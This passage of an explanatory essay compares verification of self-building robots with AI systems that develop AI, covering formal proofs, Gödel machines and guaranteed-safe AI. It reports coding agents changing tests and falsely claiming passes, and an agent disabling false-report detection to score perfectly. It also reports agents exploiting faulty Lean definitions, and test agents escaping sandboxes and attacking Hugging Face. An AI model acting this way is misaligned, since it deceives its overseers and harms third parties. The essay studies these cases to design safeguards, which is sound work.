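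In 1,000 simulated trials across ten tasks, 81% of the programs succeeded and the rest failed despite all the reviews. In a separate comparison on six tasks, the success rate was 74% with the video review and 71% without it. With about 600 trials of each version, chance could explain that difference. The reviews may also miss the first model's mistakes. If that model leaves a constraint off the list, the model that compares the code with the list won't detect the omission.

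In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025), Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich let a swarm replace its code during a mission. The robots had to move forward in a square formation but started with no code for avoiding obstacles. When they got stuck, the lead robot requested better code from DeepSeek R1, a language model. The request described the robots, the mission, the required code format, and the positions of the robots and obstacles the lead robot had detected. The lead robot installed the new code and passed it to its neighbors, which passed it on to the rest. The published procedure has no step for testing the code before the robots run it.

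The swarm completed the mission in 17 of 20 simulated trials with 34 robots. In the other three, the new code had removed the mechanism that let the leader detect stuck robots, and some robots were left behind while the rest finished. This kind of failure is particularly bad because the lost mechanism would have prompted another repair. Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between code that can change and code that can't. They also ran one demonstration with six physical robots, which isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

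*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same laboratory, adds more checks before the robots move. A person demonstrates hand gestures and describes what the swarm should do in response to each. A language model writes state machines for these behaviors but never commands the robots directly. If the code doesn't compile, the system sends it back to the model for correction. Once it compiles, the operator can watch the behavior in a simulator and ask for changes before using it.

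Nazzari and colleagues compared the generated behaviors with 15 designed by hand. Over 270 trials with three language models, 91.4% of the generated behaviors were close enough to count as successes. Creating new shapes was the hardest task, and only about 69% of attempts succeeded when the request had a medium or low level of detail. The comparison used the positions the code assigned to the robots, so it didn't test whether the robots could reach them without colliding.

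Code that compiles can still be wrong. During one simulated mission, an operator stopped the robots and asked for two new gestures, one to stretch the formation vertically and one to stretch it horizontally. The new code ran, but both gestures did the same thing. The operator described the problem, and the model fixed it by changing one line. A person watching 50 robots from above can easily spot such a mistake, but Nazzari and colleagues point out that real-world operators are unlikely to have that view.

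In live tests, three operators completed all 18 trials with 50 simulated robots, including trials with heavy noise in the wheels. The operators could correct errors as they went, so these results describe a person and a swarm working together. In one noisy trial, an operator needed 205 gestures for a task that had taken 26 without noise.

### Machines that build and enlarge machines

Programs can also design robots' bodies. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) presents legs that each have their own battery, computer and motor. A design algorithm searches for useful ways to combine them, with some legs serving as a backbone or another part of the body. People bolt the legs together by hand, so they can inspect each design before it moves, but they have less opportunity to do so when robots do the assembly.

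Wyder and colleagues (2025) built robots that grow by absorbing parts. The basic unit is a bar that can lengthen and shorten, with magnetic connectors at its ends. In demonstrations, separate bars joined into flat shapes, a flat shape folded itself into a tetrahedron, and a tetrahedron picked up another bar to use as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster going downhill. People manufactured all the bars and steered them remotely, so the robots did not decide for themselves how to grow. The researchers tested each new body by running it, which is reasonable for a small robot in a laboratory but would be a poor way to find out whether a large structure can support its own weight.

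Abdel-Rahman and colleagues (2022) designed assembler robots made of the same kind of blocks they build with. In principle, such a robot can extend a structure, build another robot like itself, or build a larger robot to handle larger pieces. A planning program determines when making more robots would speed up the job. The multiplying swarms were simulated, and the physical demonstrations were far more modest. People also had to supply finished blocks, including those with motors and electronics. The simulations test the building plan, but they can't show that a particular new robot has sound connections.

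In the TERMES staircase test, about 10% of block placements failed. If a robot that builds copies of itself had the same failure rate and needed 20 placements per copy, only about 12% of its copies would be free of errors. Even if 90% of copies were good, ten generations in a row would all be good only about 35% of the time. Inspecting each robot before it starts building would keep most faults from spreading, as long as the inspection didn't rely on equipment with the same fault.

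Kriegman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated copying over several generations, but with living cells. They made small swimming clusters from frog cells and put them in a dish with loose cells. The swimming clusters pushed the loose cells into piles, and large enough piles developed into new swimming clusters. Ordinary round clusters produced at most two generations. An evolutionary search in simulation then found that a shape like an open mouth should gather cells better, and parents with this shape produced up to four.

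People shaped the first parents by hand, supplied fresh loose cells and moved the offspring to new dishes. The simulation tested the parent's shape before anyone built it, but the offspring grew into round clusters instead of inheriting that shape. Even a perfect test of the parent would therefore not have covered its offspring.

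## What carries over to AI systems that build or modify AI

Kriegman and colleagues could test a living parent's shape in simulation, but its offspring grew into a different shape. AI developers have a similar problem, because AI models now write much of the code used to build their successors, and tests of one model may reveal little about the next.

Some links between the two fields already exist. AERoS, the safety-case process for swarms, adapts guidance for machine-learning components, and researchers now study safety cases for the most advanced AI models. The more specific parallels below, with the three squares, TERMES and the arm that checks its own motions, are inferences and do not appear in the works on AI.

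### How much of the work AI already does

*Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing 80% of the company's production code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also describes a possible end point, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says that Anthropic has not reached it.

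In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If "leads" means roughly what it normally does, people still direct most of the work, even though they write little of the code.

AI can also carry out whole research projects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that ScientistTwo, a Google system, improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine-learning problems taken from conference papers. The average cost in a sample of 33 problems was about $3,800 per problem. Every problem came with a dataset and a program that scored the results, which much research lacks.

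OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published a longer record of its progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for tracking *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the figures for 13 OpenAI models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast.

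These figures show that models are improving faster, but not how much of the improvement is due to AI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

AI systems may produce work faster than people can check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of *agents* (language models that run in a loop and use tools) a research topic and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

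### What stays fixed while the rest changes

When TERMES robots build, the structure changes but the rules, the target and the compiler do not, so a single proof can cover every step. An AI system that develops AI may be able to change the code, the training data, the training goal and the tests.

According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), coding agents sometimes avoid or change tests, write code that works only for the tested cases, or report that tests have passed when they haven't. A TERMES robot can misplace a block, but it can't edit the plan to make the misplaced block count as correct. The closest robot example is the swarm in which new code written by a language model removed the mechanism for detecting stuck robots.

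Robot rules are also short, and in most of the systems with proofs, every robot follows the same rules. A person can read the single rule for the three squares, or even the 236 rules for hexagonal modules. But a large language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Pachocki describes most AI methods as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a model to predict a very large body of data.

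The goals also differ. A target shape is a list of occupied cells that a program can compare with the finished structure. Nobody has an equally exact description of a safe AI. Developers can specify parts of it, such as "this program never writes to that folder", but whether a model meets a requirement like "the model doesn't mislead its users" depends on what the users believe and what they conclude from its statements.

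### Which safeguards carry over

The TERMES compiler rejects any target structure that its proof doesn't cover. Similarly, an AI developer could let an AI system change only the parts of the software that have an exact specification and an automatic check.

The restriction has to cover every route to the outcome that the developer wants to control. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity before later training), but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore leave another way to make models more capable, and Anthropic has warned that such a limit would give laboratories an incentive to use reinforcement learning. TERMES has fewer loopholes because its robots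 can reach and place blocks in only a few ways.

Each permitted move keeps both outer squares touching the middle one, so the structure stays connected after any number of moves. The same reasoning works for AI development if the invariant, the property that every change must preserve, is exact. For example, a developer could require that no new version can write to the computer that stores the tests, and check this before every update.

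Proof has a greater advantage over testing when there are many changes. Suppose each change approved by testing has an independent 1% chance of breaking the invariant without anyone noticing. After 100 changes, the invariant has only about a 37% chance of still holding. A valid proof for every change would remove this risk, as long as its assumptions remained true.

*Checking intermediate states.* The crawling module overloaded its arm at the tip, although the structure was safe before and after the move. An AI model can also cause harm before it is finished or released, so a safety check just before release can come too late. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face,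 which hosts AI models.

Robot researchers can often list the intermediate states of a move, or at least calculate the worst load. But training an AI system produces a huge number of intermediate models, and developers can test only some of them. Developers can more easily control what each version is allowed to do, for example by checking it before giving it internet access or permission to edit training code.

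The checker should sit outside the system being changed, because a pass means very little if that system can alter the test. The checker needs separate permissions and preferably separate hardware, like the safety monitor proposed for drone swarms. The Hugging Face incident shows that an isolated environment may not stay isolated when the system inside it is good at finding weaknesses.

A separate checker can still make the same mistakes as the system it checks. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, nine AI models judged the same work, but their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes. This is the problem of dependent evidence in safety cases, and adding more copies of similar models won't solve it.

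If a check on new software fails or takes too long, the developer can usually keep the old version running, whereas a robot in a half-built structure may have no safe position to return to. But restoring the old version doesn't undo messages the new one has sent or damage it has done to other systems.

### A machine that changes itself only after a proof

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much more ambitious use of proof. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

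The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a *utility function* that gives a score to each outcome. The machine then works as follows:

1. It continues to solve problems with its current code.
2. Meanwhile, the proof searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs, and divides its time among them systematically.
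3. It looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that switching to this code now will give a higher expected score than continuing to search.
4. When it finds such a pair, it installs the new code.

Suppose the machine gets one point for every delivery route it plans in the next hour. Its current code plans 100 routes per minute, or 6,000 in the hour. A rewrite would take six minutes to install and then plan 150 per minute for the remaining 54 minutes, for a total of 8,100. The machine must prove both that the rewrite would earn more points than the current code and that it can't expect to do better by waiting and looking for another rewrite.

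*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) explains that this extra requirement makes each rewrite "globally optimal". The machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, because it has to consider the larger one before switching.

"Optimal" here means optimal according to the axioms and the score. The route planner gets a point for each route, however bad, so it could prove that planning worse routes faster is an improvement. The search for robot controllers has the same weakness, since a score that ignores collisions can favor robots that collide.

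The design also puts the checker, a proof searcher, inside the code that the machine can change. Schmidhuber's short history of AI, *2006* (2007), notes that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher. In theory, this is harmless because the machine has already proved that the rewrite is beneficial. But if an axiom about the hardware is wrong, the machine may remove the part it would need to correct itself later.

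Finding the proofs is also difficult. The machine can use only improvements whose benefit it can prove from its axioms, and there may be few of these for a modern AI system. Engineers often adopt a change because it worked well in tests, even though they can't prove it will help.

### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies a problem that arises when a system that acts on proofs has to approve a successor that does the same. The parent takes an action only if its proof system, T, proves that the action is safe. Its goal is to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

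The parent can't predict everything the successor will do, or there would be little point in building it. It therefore needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The parent has to carry out this argument within T, where the second step is impossible. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could also prove that it never proves the false statement 0 = 1. T would then have proved that it is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

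*Löb's theorem* makes the obstacle more precise. Write □P for "T proves P". The theorem states that

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

The parent can prove "if my successor proves that this action is safe, then the action is safe" only if it can already prove that the action is safe, so the parent gets no benefit from the successor's greater ability to find proofs.

The parent could approve a successor that uses T if the parent used a stronger system, consisting of T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. But that successor would have the original problem when building its own successor. If the first system starts with five layers of such assumptions and each generation loses one, the fifth successor has none left and can't approve a sixth in this way. A long series of self-improvements would therefore use weaker and weaker proof systems, when the designer wants them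 to get stronger.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. In particular, they left open how a self-modifying system should make decisions when it has to reason about probabilities.

People can still verify a series of AI systems despite this obstacle by requiring every version to submit its proofs to the same checker, which people maintain and no version can change. A parent then doesn't have to prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, because the checker examines each proof when it arrives. Similarly, the self-checking arm needs approval for each new motion but never has to prove that its future approvals will be correct. People still have to assume that the proof system is sound, but the outside checker puts that assumption in one place where they can examine it.

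### Replacing proofs with tests

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the requirement for proof. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The language model stays the same while the software changes.

In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent examines records of its failures and modifies its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Keeping lower-scoring agents lets later rounds build on a change that didn't help immediately.

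The agents improved their own tools for viewing and editing files, among other changes. The share of tasks they solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. In one reported case, however, a modified agent got a perfect score on a test for false reports by disabling the detection of those reports.

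The gains are good evidence that an AI system can improve its own software without proofs. The improved agents also did better when Zhang and colleagues substituted other language models, so the changes weren't just fitted to one model. But the benchmarks measured programming ability, so they provide little evidence about safety.

Robot research suggests a partial remedy. AI developers can keep some tests out of the search, as Ligot and Birattari did with their altered simulator, and avoid using those tests to choose between versions.

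### What proof achieves for software written by AI

Proving ordinary software correct is becoming practical because language models can now write proofs. Yao tested GPT-5.4 on 423 programming tasks with exact specifications. For each task, the model had to write a program and use the proof assistant Lean to prove that the program met its specification. It solved 95% of the tasks with up to 50 model calls per task. Yao concludes that measuring further progress will require harder tasks taken from modern software.

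Nobody has to trust the model that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects invalid steps and the model can try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine the language model.

The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which can only sample the possible inputs, since even four-byte inputs number about 4.3 billion. Claude had to prove that each test program would finish normally for every input under 64 MB. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq then checked the proofs.

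According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs come to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and helped to fix hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and describes its limits:

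| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that no assertion tests for |
| Programs with a single thread | Programs in which several threads run at once |
| A model of Linux on a RISC-V processor | Differences between the model and a real computer |

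(An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code, and the program stops if the condition is false.)

The restriction to one thread excludes errors that depend on timing, like those in the robot algorithms that failed when robots acted at the same time. The choice of processor is a less serious obstacle. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more common. Human experts guided the AI models in that work.

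Code that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. For example, a program that controls access to a laboratory's computers could run without crashing and let everyone in. Anthropic also used Claude to prove a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This proof was possible because the standard already specified what the code should do.

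Some of this work already concerns software for building AI. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a toolkit for building AI agents into formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on timing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call the result good news but say it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in arguing that expert help is still necessary, but their argument is sound because fixing 16 bugs doesn't show that no others remain.

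All of these proofs concern conventional code. They could make the software that trains, stores and confines an AI model more reliable, but they don't show how the model itself will behave.

### Proofs accepted through a faulty definition

A program that writes proofs may also find ways to make the theorem easier. In a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues, a swarm of AI research agents worked on 71 tasks in Lean. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that solutions to 34 of these tasks were accepted because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

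The three squares show how this can happen. Suppose someone defines a line as any connected arrangement in which no module touches more than two others. The L would then count as a line, so it would be easy to prove that the modules always form a line. Lean would accept the proof, and every step would be correct.

Other shortcuts are easier to detect. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, including this placeholder. A faulty definition doesn't appear on that list because it changes what the theorem means.

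These errors aren't always deliberate. Human reviewers of a formal proof in physics found that a statement was true only because the set of functions it referred to contained just the zero function. A 2026 audit found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean problems, including statements whose conditions could never be met.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that this is much less work than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. They suggest that AI agents could do some of the comparison, while people recheck a random sample to measure the agents' error rate. For AI that develops AI, it would be prudent to stop the system that writes the proof from changing the definitions.

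### The case for proof-based AI safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proof for AI systems themselves. Their approach has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

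The self-checking arm has the same structure on a small scale, although its designers arrived at that structure through robotics. Its world model includes the maximum speed and acceleration of a human arm, its specification states that the robot must be stationary when it touches a person, and its verifier checks each motion in advance.

The main argument for this approach is that tests can't cover every situation a capable, autonomous system will meet. A proof covers all the situations in the world model, including those nobody thought to test. It can also be about the system's actions instead of its internal workings. The arm's check would work equally well if a neural network had planned the motion, so people may not need to understand a model to limit what it does.

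Proofs now take less effort, which strengthens the case for formal verification, because the effort required was a major reason few developers used it. The remaining work is harder to automate. Tolmach and Klaus write that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

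Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a more basic objection. A proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee something about the physical world only if the model is accurate and someone has measured the starting conditions well enough. Dickson doubts that this is possible for the most serious threats from AI, which involve people, biology and whole societies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts part of this objection. It includes formal verification as evidence, but makes the quality of that evidence depend on how well the verified model matches the real system.

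Defenders can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. The arm's computer uses a limit on how fast a person's hand can move, without predicting where the hand will go. An overcautious model makes the arm stop more often than necessary but doesn't make it unsafe.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether such cautious limits exist for the danger in question. Human anatomy limits how far a hand can travel in 0.2 seconds. No comparable limit is known for what a persuasive message could lead a person to do, or for what other people might do with new software. A limit that covered every possibility would probably rule out almost everything useful.

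Proof-based safety is therefore most plausible for narrow tasks with measurable effects, such as controlling a machine or checking who can change a file. It is much less plausible for designing a new AI system. The designer's immediate output may be only a training program, and the verifier would have to predict what the trained model will do later, in situations that the world model may not include. The verifier could more realistically check that the training program stays within its computing budget and can't change its own tests, and then require the new model to get approval for its own actions.
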